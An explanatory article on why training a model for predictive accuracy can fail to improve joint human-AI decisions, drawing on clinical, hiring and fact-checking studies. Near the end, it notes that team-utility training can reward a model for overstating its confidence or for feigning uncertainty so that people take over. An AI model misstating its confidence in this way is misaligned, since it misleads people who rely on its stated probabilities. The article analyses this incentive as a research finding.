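# Why supervised learning proxies can fail as objectives for human-machine decision systems

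## What would a dataset of joint decisions contain, and why is there usually none?

In a human-machine decision system, a person and a model together produce a final decision, called the joint decision. Federal pretrial officers in the United States see a risk assessment before they set bail, doctors work with decision-support software, and managers consult pre-employment assessments before they hire. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, give these examples and note that the person has final authority in each. Results therefore depend on the joint decision.

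Developers nevertheless tend to train the model by itself to predict something that existing records contain, such as whether a patient returned to hospital within a month. This is a supervised proxy, a prediction problem with available labels that stands in for the quality of the joint decision. Developers use proxies mostly because they lack the data to do anything else.

### Supervised learning

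In supervised learning a developer starts from a set of examples. Each example pairs an input x, such as a patient's record, with a label y, such as whether the patient had a disease. The recorded quantity that supplies the labels is the target variable. A learning algorithm then searches a family of functions for a function f whose output f(x) comes close to y. A loss function ℓ measures how far off each output is; the simplest one counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average loss over n examples is the empirical risk:

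(1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Training means making this number small. Even a plain count of errors is hard to minimise because it changes in jumps. Developers usually minimise a smoother "surrogate" loss instead, as Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI, Meet Human*, their survey of systems that combine people and models.

A low loss on old examples is of little use unless the model also has a low loss on new ones. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) describes generalisation as the problem of making accurate predictions for new instances from past observations. Developers usually check generalisation by holding back some examples during training and measuring the loss on those.

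The loss compares the label yᵢ with the model's output f(xᵢ) and leaves out the clinician's decision, so a small loss means only that the model predicts well. To train on the joint decision, a developer would need a dataset that contains the decision a clinician would make after reading f(xᵢ) and some record of how well each possible decision would have turned out. The first would replace f(xᵢ) in the loss, and the second would replace yᵢ.

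### Advice, division and combination

In the most familiar arrangement, the model advises by showing a recommendation or a score, and the person decides every case. Punzi and colleagues give the example of a dermatologist who looks at an image of a skin lesion alongside the model's verdict and accepts or rejects the verdict.

A model and a person can also divide the cases, with the model deciding some and leaving the rest to the person. Researchers call this deferral. Alternatively, both can answer the same case, and a formula combines their answers. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) analyses one such formula, a weighted average. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines combinations of answers that the person and the model give independently.

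A system that assigns each case to either the model or the expert will fail when both would answer wrongly, but one that combines their information can still succeed. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) presents an artificial task with two yes-or-no features and four classes, in which the model receives one feature and the expert the other. If the two features together determine the class, and each side guesses "no" for the feature it lacks, both answer wrongly when both features are "yes". A procedure that pooled the features would get these cases right.

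### Notation for a treatment decision

Take a clinician deciding whether to treat a patient, with a model that gives advice. The symbols below largely follow McLaughlin and Spiess.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| X | what the model sees | the patient's electronic record |
| U | what only the person sees | how the patient looks, moves and talks |
| R | the recommendation | 1 (treat), 0 (do not treat) or ∅ (no recommendation) |
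| D | the final decision | 1 (treat) or 0 (do not treat) |
| Y | the outcome | how the patient fares |
| Y(1), Y(0) | the potential outcomes | how the patient would fare with treatment, and without it |

U is rarely empty. For example, Rastogi and colleagues note that a doctor can see a patient's physical condition, which is hard to encode for a machine.

A potential outcome is the outcome that would follow a given decision, whether or not anyone makes that decision. The notation comes from causal inference, and McLaughlin and Spiess trace it to the statistician Donald Rubin. The effect of treating this patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Once the clinician has decided, the hospital can observe only Y(1) if D = 1, or only Y(0) if D = 0.

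McLaughlin and Spiess apply the same idea to the clinician. D(1) is what the clinician would do if told to treat, D(0) is what the clinician would do if told not to, and D(∅) is the active decision, which the clinician makes when the model is in use but gives no recommendation on this case. Each is yes or no, so there are eight possible patterns. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that advice can only move a decision towards what it recommends, which rules out patterns such as always doing the opposite of the advice. Four patterns remain, each determined by the active decision and by compliance, which is whether the clinician adopts a recommendation when given one.

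### The ideal dataset

Here are three rows of the ideal dataset, written with these symbols, for invented patients. An outcome of 1 means recovery.

| Patient | X | U | D(0) | D(∅) | D(1) | Y(0) | Y(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | raised marker | short of breath | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | raised marker | walks in comfortably | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cleo | normal marker | severe pain | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

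A developer could score any advice policy from this table without running it. Ana and Ben have the same record, so the model must give the same output for both. If it recommends treatment, the clinician treats both, and only Ana recovers. If it makes no recommendation, the clinician treats only Ana, and both recover. For Cleo, advice not to treat would turn a good decision into a bad one. Choosing the policy with the best total score is a small-scale version of the formal objective for a joint system.

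A real table would have to be much wider. If the model displayed a whole-number percentage instead of one of three messages, each row would need 101 potential decisions. The response to a message can also depend on the policy behind it. As McLaughlin and Spiess note, a recommendation to hire may influence people differently when the algorithm recommends everybody than when it recommends a few. Their online experiment had five types of applicant and three possible messages, which allows 3⁵ = 243 policies. They tested five, including the one that never sends a recommendation.

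The other arrangements need less data. If the person answers before seeing any model output and a formula then produces the final decision, the dataset needs to contain only the decision the person makes without a model. Deferral is similar, although a clinician who knows that the model deferred a case may treat it differently.

### Why the columns are empty

Nobody has worked with the model before launch, so hospital records from that period contain only unaided decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess note that such records don't show whether people would follow the model's recommendations, or what they would do when it makes none, since the lack of a recommendation may itself be informative. A hospital could deploy a first version and record how people respond, but those responses would be to that version, and the next round of training would produce a different one.

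Developers could instead pay experts to work through cases in advance. Expert labels for a whole dataset may be prohibitively expensive, according to *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), because standard datasets have grown to millions of examples. In *FiFAR* (2023), Alves, Sampaio and colleagues wrote that they knew of only two public real-world datasets suitable for training a system that assigns cases among several experts. One held 4,374 chest X-rays and the other 1,471 tweets.

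After launch, the logs record only responses to the advice that the model actually gave, so each row has one of the three potential decisions. Even that decision can be ambiguous, because a clinician who treats after the model recommends treatment may have followed the advice or may have meant to treat anyway. Some researchers get around this by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) draws on a collection of more than 30,000 interactions, each with the person's initial response, the model's recommendation and the final response. The seven clinical studies in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) follow the same order; in one, 12 radiologists classified 120 knee lesions with help from a simulated AI. When the first answer and the advice differ, such records show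 whether the person switched. They don't show what the person would have done with the opposite advice, and people who have already committed to an answer may respond differently from people who see the advice from the start.

The data must also show whether the joint decision was right. McLaughlin and Spiess define a mistake as the gain from reversing a decision, Y(1 − D) − Y(D), where the first term is the unobserved outcome of the decision not made. In some tasks, a single measurement can supply both potential outcomes. An applicant's ability is the same whether or not the firm hires them, so a reliable measure of ability would do this, and a confirmed diagnosis can too. Often, though, organisations record the outcome only for cases decided in a certain way (selective labels). *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that the person making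 that selection may know things the recorded data omit.

Some datasets have no confirmed answers, so researchers substitute other people's opinions. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) uses an image benchmark with 30 annotators per image. The true label is the majority answer, and the "human decision" is one annotator's answer, drawn at random from the same 30. In such data, a human decision counts as wrong only if it differs from the majority answer.

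### How close researchers have come

*A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes Collab-CXR, which fills more of the table than most datasets. 227 radiologists assessed 324 past chest X-ray cases with and without predictions from a model called CheXpert, and with and without the patient's clinical history. CheXpert uses only the image, so showing or hiding the history varies part of U, which ordinary records never do. In one of the experiment's three designs, each radiologist read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart, so the dataset includes the same radiologist's judgment of the same patient with and without advice.

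Even this dataset has gaps. It covers only one model, so nobody knows how the readers would have responded to a different prediction for the same X-ray. The cases were historical, and no patient's treatment depended on the readings. Most chest conditions have no definitive diagnosis, so the pooled judgment of five specialist radiologists was used as the correct answer. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reports mean accuracy of 90.09% without the model and 90.61% with it, where accuracy means agreement with that panel.

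The datasets of joint decisions that do exist are also small. CheXpert's developers trained it on 224,316 radiographs, roughly 700 times the number of cases in Collab-CXR. *Beyond AI advice* lists ten earlier datasets on people working with AI, which together hold 41,809 choices by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. That is enough to study how people respond to advice, but very little for training a large model from scratch.

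Some researchers simulate the missing data. Alves and colleagues built 50 synthetic fraud analysts. Kesgin (2026), in *HCCD-DS v2*, says that records linking context, advice, human action and outcome are scarce, and offers 15,000 simulated decisions instead. In Kesgin's simulation, a user's trust falls three times as fast after a failure as it rises after a success, and the least expert users override the model 4% of the time. Kesgin chose these numbers, guided by earlier literature. The data are therefore useful for comparing algorithms under known conditions, but are not evidence of how real clinicians behave.

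### What organisations have instead

A causal diagram helps show what ordinary datasets lack, and *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents one for decision support in general. In the notation used here, the model turns the record into advice (X → R), the clinician responds to the advice (R → D) and to private information (U → D), and the decision affects the outcome (D → Y). X and U are also linked directly to Y, because a sicker patient tends to fare worse whatever the decision.

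| Dataset | What it shows | What it leaves unseen |
|---|---|---|
| (X, Y) | how outcomes vary with the record | R → D, U → D, D → Y, and the link from U to Y |
| (X, unaided decision, Y) | how people decide without a model, and what followed | all of R → D; both links from U, which also obscure D → Y |
| (X, R, D, Y) from one deployed model | how people acted on the advice they received | R → D for other advice or another model; both links from U, which also obscure D → Y |

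The links from U cause a problem in the lower two rows because the clinician acts on U. If treated patients do worse, the treatment may be harmful, or the clinician may have recognized the gravely ill patients and treated them. If the dataset doesn't include U, the analyst needs additional assumptions to tell these explanations apart.

Deployment logs from a fixed model contain no like-for-like comparison of two recommendations. The model gives the same advice for identical records, so patients who received different recommendations also had different records. An organisation can create a comparison by varying the advice at random, but few routine logs come from such an experiment.

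McLaughlin and Spiess work out when the simpler datasets would be enough. Data on (X, Y) suffice if people follow every recommendation and have no private information to add. If people follow every recommendation but decide some cases better by themselves, the designer also needs data on their unaided decisions, and must assume that they decide the same way when the model is running but makes no recommendation. Both results also require that the outcome of each possible decision can be determined from the records, as it might be from a confirmed diagnosis. If people follow only some recommendations, neither dataset is generally enough to identify the best advice.

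## Why can the best predictor be a poor adviser?

Suppose that 100 patients have identical records and 60 of them are ill. At the bedside, the clinician recognises 40 of the ill patients and treats them whatever the model recommends. Of the other 60 patients, 20 are ill, but the clinician cannot tell which ones and follows the model for all 60. A decision is correct if it treats an ill patient or leaves a healthy one untreated.

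Since the records are identical, the model has to give everyone the same advice. A model trained to predict illness would recommend treatment, which is right for 60 patients out of 100.

| Advice | Patients for whom it is right | Correct decisions among the 40 | Correct decisions among the 60 | Total correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 60 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Do not treat | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 |

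The less accurate advice produces 20 more correct decisions. The clinician treats the 40 recognised patients either way, so the advice matters only for the other 60, most of whom are healthy. If the clinician always complied, "treat" would do better, with 60 correct decisions compared with 40 for "do not treat".

The predictor correctly estimates that 60% of patients with this record are ill, and more data of the same kind would only confirm this. But that rate is an average over all 100 patients, including 40 whose treatment the advice cannot change.

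### The objective for advice

McLaughlin and Spiess write the goal of an advice policy as maximising

E[Y(D(R))]

This is the average outcome, over all cases, of the decisions people make after seeing the recommendation. A designer who ignores the person's response maximises E[Y(R)] instead, as if every recommendation took effect automatically. The solution to that simpler problem, which they call the automation benchmark, depends only on the average effect of treatment among patients with the same record:

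τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

The benchmark recommends treatment if τ(x) is positive. In the example, a correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Compared with no treatment, treatment gains a point for each ill patient and loses one for each healthy patient, so τ(x) = (60 − 40)/100 = +0.2.

McLaughlin and Spiess split the full objective into two parts. The triage effect is the average outcome if the person followed every recommendation and, where the model made none, decided exactly as they would without a model. The response effect is whatever the person's actual behaviour adds or subtracts. With D₀ for the unaided decision, and 1(·) equal to 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, the parts are:

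Triage effect = E[Y(R)·1(R ≠ ∅) + Y(D₀)·1(R = ∅)]

Response effect = E[(Y(D) − Y(R))·1(R ≠ ∅) + (Y(D) − Y(D₀))·1(R = ∅)]

For the 100 patients, "treat" has a triage effect of 60 correct decisions and a response effect of zero, because the clinician treats everyone. "Do not treat" has a triage effect of only 40, but the clinician overrides it 40 times and is right each time, so the response effect is +40. Training the model to predict illness more accurately improves the triage effect but does not optimize for the response effect.

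McLaughlin and Spiess assume that advice can only move a decision towards what it recommends. They call this monotonicity and write it as D(0) ≤ D(∅) ≤ D(1). The assumption could fail if the advice were bad enough to be worth defying, or if the lack of a recommendation were informative, as with a hiring algorithm that makes recommendations only about bad candidates. They also assume that advice affects the outcome only through the decision. That would be false if, say, a recommendation to treat made the clinician carry out the treatment less carefully.

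Let C equal 1 if the person complies and 0 if they ignore the advice, and let τ now stand for the effect on an individual patient, Y(1) − Y(0). The value of a policy is then

E[Y(D(∅))] + E[τ·(1 − D(∅))·C·1(R = 1)] − E[τ·D(∅)·C·1(R = 0)]

The first term is the value of the active decisions, which the clinician makes when the model gives no recommendation. The second adds the effects on patients whom a "treat" recommendation moves into treatment. The third subtracts the effects on patients whom a "do not treat" recommendation moves out of treatment. A patient the clinician would have treated anyway has D(∅) = 1 and drops out of the second term. A patient for whom the clinician ignores the advice has C = 0 and drops out of the second and third terms.

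Whether to recommend treatment for record x depends on E[τ | X = x, D(∅) = 0, C = 1], the average effect among people whose decision the recommendation would change. For a recommendation against treatment, the relevant group has D(∅) = 1 and C = 1. Neither condition uses the overall average τ(x). The average effect of treatment is +0.2 across all 100 patients, but it is (20 − 40)/60, or about −0.33, among the 60 for whom the clinician complies.

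The formula gives the same totals as the table whatever the clinician would do without a recommendation. If the clinician would leave all 60 untreated, the active decisions are right for 80 patients, and advising "treat" reduces that number by 20. If the clinician would treat all 60, the active decisions are right for 60 patients, and advising "do not treat" increases that number by 20.

The reasoning comes from instrumental variables in economics and statistics. In a drug trial where some patients ignore their assignment, comparing the assigned groups can show the drug's effect only on patients whose behaviour the assignment changed. A recommendation is like the assignment, and the final decision is like taking the drug.

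### A hiring experiment

McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea in an online hiring game with 1,083 subjects. Each subject judged the same 25 fictional applicants, some good and some bad, and could win a $2 bonus if a randomly chosen decision was correct. The subject saw the role each applicant wanted, and the algorithm saw only a personality type, labelled A to E. Every Engineering applicant was good, as were 60% of Sales applicants and 40% of Communications applicants. The role and the personality type were equally informative, since a rational agent who knew only one of them would decide correctly 76% of the time.

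The experimenters assigned subjects at random to one of five arms, with about 240 in each advised arm and 120 in the control arm.

| Arm | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | none | none | none | none | 69.5% |
| Predictive | don't hire | hire | hire | hire | 76.2% |
| Complementary | don't hire | hire | hire | don't hire | 81.6% |
| Triage | don't hire | none | hire | hire | 78.8% |
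| Complementary triage | don't hire | none | hire | don't hire | 80.1% |

The predictive algorithm recommends hiring an applicant if at least half of all applicants with the same personality type are good, so it is the most accurate algorithm possible using personality type alone. The complementary algorithm applies the same rule after leaving Engineering applicants out of the calculation, on the assumption that subjects will hire them anyway. The triage algorithm makes no recommendation when its information is too weak to outweigh what the subject knows from the role. Complementary triage combines the complementary and triage approaches.

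The predictive and complementary algorithms differ only in their advice on type E. The figures that McLaughlin and Spiess report imply that three of the five type-E applicants were good: both engineers and one of the other three. "Hire" is therefore the more accurate advice for the type overall. But, as in the 100-patient problem, a subject who hires engineers regardless of the advice needs it only for the other three applicants, two of whom are bad.

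If subjects had followed every recommendation, they would have made 18 of 25 decisions correctly (72%) with the complementary algorithm and 19 (76%) with the predictive one. Subjects went against the complementary algorithm in 25.6% of decisions and got 81.6% right, a response effect of nearly ten percentage points. They went against the predictive algorithm in 19.7% of decisions and got almost exactly 76% right, the same as if they had always followed it. All three algorithms designed around the subjects' own knowledge led to complementarity, meaning better results than either the subjects or the best algorithm achieved alone, but the predictive algorithm did not.

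A perfectly rational subject would have done best with complementary triage, making one mistake in 25. Real subjects did no better with it than with the simpler complementary algorithm; the difference between 80.1% and 81.6% is within the noise. Without advice, subjects hired applicants for each role roughly in proportion to how many were good, although they would have earned more by hiring every Sales applicant and no Communications applicant. This helps explain the result, because subjects fall back on that kind of judgment when an algorithm gives no advice. Withholding advice can still be worthwhile, and subjects in the triage arm did do better than those in the predictive arm. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) likewise found in a large experiment that people decided better when an algorithm advised only where it was likely to help than when it advised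 every time.

The complementary algorithm recommends rejecting a group in which most applicants are good, but people seem to have used its advice well because they understood what it left out. Subjects in the experiment could see which personality types received which recommendation, and a note reminded them that the algorithm had no information about the role. The gains were larger among subjects who answered every question about their algorithm correctly. Such recommendations could still strike people as misleading. A clinician who found out that "do not treat" covered a group with a 60% illness rate might stop trusting the model.

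Random assignment makes the comparison between arms trustworthy, and one counterexample is enough to refute the idea that the most accurate algorithm must be the best adviser. The experiment does not show how often the problem arises in hospitals or courts, or how large it is there. McLaughlin and Spiess chose the applicant pool so that subjects would be certain about one group and unsure about the rest. They also knew exactly how role, personality and ability were related, which is private information that real developers lack. When they set that knowledge aside and used only the control arm's records, their method of learning from unaided mistakes could produce either the predictive or the complementary algorithm, depending on what they assumed about compliance.

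The subjects were also a selected group. About 35% of the 1,675 people who began the survey failed the opening comprehension questions and could not continue. Of the 961 who received recommendations, 376 later got at least one question about their own algorithm wrong, and these subjects showed no complementarity with any algorithm. But they did as well as everyone else with the predictive algorithm, which suggests that plain predictions are safer for people who will not study how the advice works. Because subjects never learned whether their decisions were right, the experiment could not show how trust changes with experience.

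### Advice that repeats what the person knows

A recommendation can also fail because it tells the person little that is new. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, study a person who combines private information with a signal from a model. For squared error and similar losses they prove that

loss without advice − loss with advice = marginal value of the advice − cost of misusing it

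The marginal value is how much the advice would reduce the loss if the person combined it perfectly with what they already know. The misuse term measures how far the person's actual decisions are from that ideal. The equation has no separate term for the model's accuracy.

Amin and colleagues treat each source as an average of many small clues of equal quality. For example, one model might draw on 50 clues, 45 of which the doctor already knows, while another draws on only 20, all new to the doctor. The first model is the better predictor, but the second gives this doctor information from 20 new clues instead of five.

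Two weak signals can also be much more useful together than separately. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects 0.1% of people. The doctor and the model each independently detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. A positive result from either, considered alone, means a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment, while two positives raise the chance to 83.1%. Tested alone, the model would look almost useless for this decision.

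People who don't notice the overlap between their own knowledge and the model's count the shared evidence twice. Amin and colleagues show what happens when someone treats the two sources as fully independent. If the person already knows more than half of the model's clues, advice from a weak model makes decisions worse than no advice. A stronger model's advice can help, but once the model is strong enough, it does better alone than the advised person does. The range of model precision in which the person and model do best together can be narrow. If precision is one over the variance of a source's error, and the person's signal is as precise as the background knowledge available to everyone, then with 67% overlap their formulas imply that the advised person beats both the person alone and the model alone only when the model's precision is between about 0.68 and 1.10 times the person's.

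Combining forecasts can reduce accuracy even when every forecaster is calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if 60% of the cases given a 60% chance turn out positive, and likewise for every other probability. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities from two or more forecasters into a yes-or-no answer will sometimes do worse than the least accurate forecaster, unless it essentially always follows the same one.

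An invented set of 240 patients shows how this can happen:

| Model's probability | Clinician's probability | Patients | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 30 | 30 |
| 30% | 60% | 30 | 30 |
| 60% | 0% | 20 | 0 |
| 0% | 60% | 20 | 0 |
| 30% | 0% | 70 | 0 |
| 0% | 30% | 70 | 0 |

Both forecasters are calibrated. For example, the model gives 50 patients a 60% chance of illness, and 30 of them are ill. If the hospital used either forecaster alone and diagnosed illness whenever the probability was above 50%, it would be right for 190 patients. If it instead followed whichever forecaster was more confident, it would be right for only 180. When one gives 60% and the other 30%, this rule follows the 30% forecast, because that implies a 70% chance that the patient is healthy, but all 60 of those patients are ill. Calibration describes how each forecaster's probabilities relate to the outcome, but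 the hospital also needs to know how likely illness is when the two disagree.

Byun and Wilder (2026) identify a more favourable case in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, where the model's errors are negatively correlated with the person's. The model then tends to err in the opposite direction from the person, and a decision-maker can guarantee an improvement without knowing exactly how good each source is. A developer who compares candidate models only by each model's accuracy does not measure this correlation.

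### When the best predictor is the best adviser

Prediction is sometimes enough. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the automation benchmark is the best adviser if people comply with every recommendation and, for every record, their own decisions would do no better on average than the recommended action. People who always comply and have no private information meet both conditions. If the model must recommend something in every case, perfect compliance is enough by itself, because the person's own judgment never affects a decision.

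Imperfect compliance does not always make the best predictor a poor adviser. Suppose the clinician in the opening example treated 40 of the 100 patients, chosen at random, whatever the model advised. About 24 of those 40 would be ill, and so would 36 of the remaining 60. "Treat" would still give 60 correct decisions, while "do not treat" would give 24 + 24 = 48. When compliance and active decisions are unrelated to who benefits from treatment, the patients whose decisions change are a representative sample of everyone with that record, so the average effect among them is still τ(x). The best predictor can be a poor adviser when people override it for reasons that are not in the record.

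Economists have also argued that prediction deserves more attention than it gets. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds must decide whether to carry an umbrella, and someone facing a drought must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. Write D for the decision, W for the amount of rain and π for the payoff. Changing the decision changes the payoff by

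dπ/dD = ∂π/∂D + (∂π/∂W)·(∂W/∂D)

The first term is the direct benefit of the decision. An umbrella's benefit depends on how much it rains, so estimating it requires a prediction. The second term depends on whether the decision causes rain. Umbrellas don't, so deciding whether to carry one is purely a prediction problem. Deciding whether to do a rain dance is a purely causal problem because the dance has no direct benefit.

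Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery is painful and takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They took 98,090 Medicare patients who had the surgery in 2010 and trained a model on two thirds of them to predict death between one and twelve months later. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation might have caused them. About 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk died in that window, compared with 4.2% of all the patients. In a simulation for all of Medicare, giving that tenth's operations to eligible patients at moderate risk avoided 10,512 futile procedures and redirected $158 million a year. It also postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year.

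The simulation assumes that the new allocation takes effect. If surgeons instead received the risk scores as advice, the result would depend on which patients they reconsidered. They might already be turning away the frailest patients, or ignore a high score for someone who looked robust.

Passing the umbrella test therefore does not show that a good predictor will be a good adviser. The 100-patient example passes, because treating patients does not change whether they were already ill. McLaughlin and Spiess note that their hiring problem is also a prediction policy problem, because anyone who knew both the role and the personality type would need only a prediction of ability. The test covers only how the decision affects the outcome, and in both examples the trouble lies in how the advice affects the decision.

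### When the person adds nothing

If a person's changes to a model's recommendations make results worse on average, an organisation can let the model decide, and accuracy is then the right objective. Some experts have this problem. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues report in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that judges appear to treat noise as signal. The gains they simulate come from basing decisions on the algorithm's predictions, and they stress that realising such gains requires being clear about how predictions lead to decisions.

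*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) makes a detailed case for automation with an experiment on fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true. They were shown a calibrated probability from the language model GPT-4o that each statement was true, and they could search the web. People improved on the model when it was unsure. At a displayed probability of 50%, they were right 62% of the time. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed the model. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model was certain than when it was completely unsure.

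Participants fell short of an ideal reasoner with the same evidence mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their tendency to give the model too little weight would have added only 0.1.

A second round compared several ways of using the same model.

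| Arrangement | Correct classifications |
|---|---|
| People without the model's assessment | 68.9% |
| People who always see the assessment | 72.3% |
| Model decides everything | 73.3% |
| Model decides when confident; people decide the rest without seeing its assessment | 74.7% |
| Model decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its assessment | 74.9% |

Nearly all of the gain over full automation came from giving the uncertain statements to people. Also showing them the model's assessment added 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The advice helped only when people had to make every decision.

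People contribute even less when the model is better. Agarwal and colleagues used the responses from their first round to predict results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with access to web search. The model alone would classify 86.4% of statements correctly, people who saw its assessments 83.0%, and the best mix of the two 86.7%. The best mix would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but mostly ones on which they were barely better than the model. The room for improvement may also be smaller than the model's error rate suggests, because 12 of the 20 errors that the researchers checked by hand involved a wrong or ambiguous label.

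These participants were members of the public checking facts that a model could also look up, so they had little private information to contribute. Doctors often have more. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues) found that professional radiologists made better assessments when they received contextual information that the model lacked, but that AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. The paper concludes that, unless training or a better design can correct those mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the model alone, rather than to a radiologist who sees the model's prediction.

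## Does training on the team's result beat training for accuracy?

Ordinary supervised training scores the model's own answer. A team objective scores the joint decision instead. Let m(x) be the model's output, h(x) the person's unaided decision, and f a response model, meaning a rule that predicts the final decision from the case and those two answers. The developer puts the decision that f predicts into the average loss, where the model's output would normally go:

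(1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, m(xᵢ), h(xᵢ)))

Training on the team's result uses the same labels as training for accuracy, but the developer also needs the person's unaided decisions and has to assume or estimate f, the person's final decision after seeing the model's answer m. If the person always adopts the model's answer, f equals m and the team loss is the usual loss. If the person never adopts it, the loss is constant and training cannot improve it. Training on the team's result can therefore improve on training for accuracy only when people follow some of the model's advice but not all of it.

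### A person who accepts confident advice

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) analyze a simple response model in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* The person sees the AI's recommendation and its confidence in it, p. They either accept the recommendation or ignore it and solve the case themselves, which they do correctly with the same probability a on every case. A correct decision adds 1 to the payoff, an error subtracts β, and solving the case themselves subtracts λ for time and effort.

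| | Decision is right | Decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

The person is rational and treats p as the true probability that the recommendation is right. The expected payoffs are then:

Accept: p − (1 − p)β = (1 + β)p − β

Solve: a − (1 − a)β − λ = (1 + β)a − β − λ

Accepting is at least as good as solving when

p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

Bansal and colleagues mostly use a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so the person is always right, but solving a case uses up half the reward. The threshold is then 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Solving always earns 0.5, and accepting advice at exactly 75% confidence also earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

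Below the threshold, the person discards the recommendation and solves the case, so the payoff is 0.5 whether the model was right or wrong. Standard training still rewards improvement on these cases. Log loss, the most common surrogate for accuracy, is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gives to the true answer. Raising q from 50% to 70% cuts the log loss by 0.34 but does not change what this person does. A model that cannot fit every case well might help the team more by giving up accuracy below the threshold to produce more correct answers above it.

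Bansal and colleagues tested this on two synthetic datasets and four real ones, two on credit, one on recidivism and one on deaths in hospital. They trained a linear model and a small neural network on each, for 12 comparisons with accuracy training. They measured the payoff in two ways. Empirical utility applies the payoff table to the actual right and wrong answers. Expected utility does the same for cases the person solves, but for cases where the person accepts the model's answer, it uses the probability the model gave to the true answer. They trained on expected utility because empirical utility changes in jumps, so gradient-based training cannot optimize it directly.

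Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons and expected utility rose in ten, as they had hoped. Empirical utility, however, fell in nine. Three of the linear models show the range:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Expected utility | Empirical utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1 (synthetic) | 0.858 → 0.693 | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |
| MIMIC (hospital deaths) | 0.881 → 0.877 | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
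| Fico (credit risk) | 0.729 → 0.482 | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |

(For Scenario1, the paper's prose gives the new expected utility as 0.606, but its tables consistently report a gain of 0.102, which makes it 0.626.)

On Fico, the model trained on the team's result learned to be unsure about everything, so the person solved every case, for a utility of 0.5. Bansal and colleagues point out that the accuracy-trained model had an expected utility of only 0.487, less than the person would get alone, and they ask whether a model should be deployed at all in such a case. But the same model had an empirical utility of 0.575, so judged by actual answers it was helping, and training on the team's result removed that help.

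Accuracy and the team's result don't always improve together. For example, suppose 100 cases have identical records and the answer is "yes" for 80 of them.

| Model's probability of "yes" | Person's response | Expected utility | Empirical utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | solves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | accepts | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 100% | accepts | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The correct probability, 80%, gets the lowest expected utility, 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36, even though it leads to the same decisions as 100%. Training on this measure can reward a model for overstating its confidence, or for being so unsure that the person takes over. Overstatement is a particular problem because the response model assumes that people can rely on the model's stated confidence.

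Bansal and colleagues checked whether poor optimisation was to blame. They cut the datasets down to two features and searched exhaustively through linear models, which avoids getting stuck in a local optimum. Expected utility again rose on all six datasets, while empirical utility fell on five. When they searched directly for the highest empirical utility, they found models that beat the accuracy-trained ones on four of the six. So better models for the joint decision existed, but minimising the training loss was a poor way to find them.

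The flat region below the threshold also made training difficult. A newly initialised model is unsure about almost everything, so small changes to it leave the team's payoff unchanged and provide no gradient for training. Bansal and colleagues therefore had to start from a model already trained for accuracy. Their experiments included no human subjects, and the results are best read as an early demonstration that a team objective can change a model's behaviour. The evidence that this change is an improvement is mixed.

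### Weighting cases by the person's confidence

People also respond to how sure they are themselves. Mahmood, Lu and Yin, in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, assume that a person keeps their own answer when their self-confidence s is above some threshold and adopts the model's answer otherwise. The threshold varies between people and occasions. If F(s) is the probability that it lies below s, the expected loss on a case is

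F(s) × (loss from the person's answer) + (1 − F(s)) × (loss from the model's answer)

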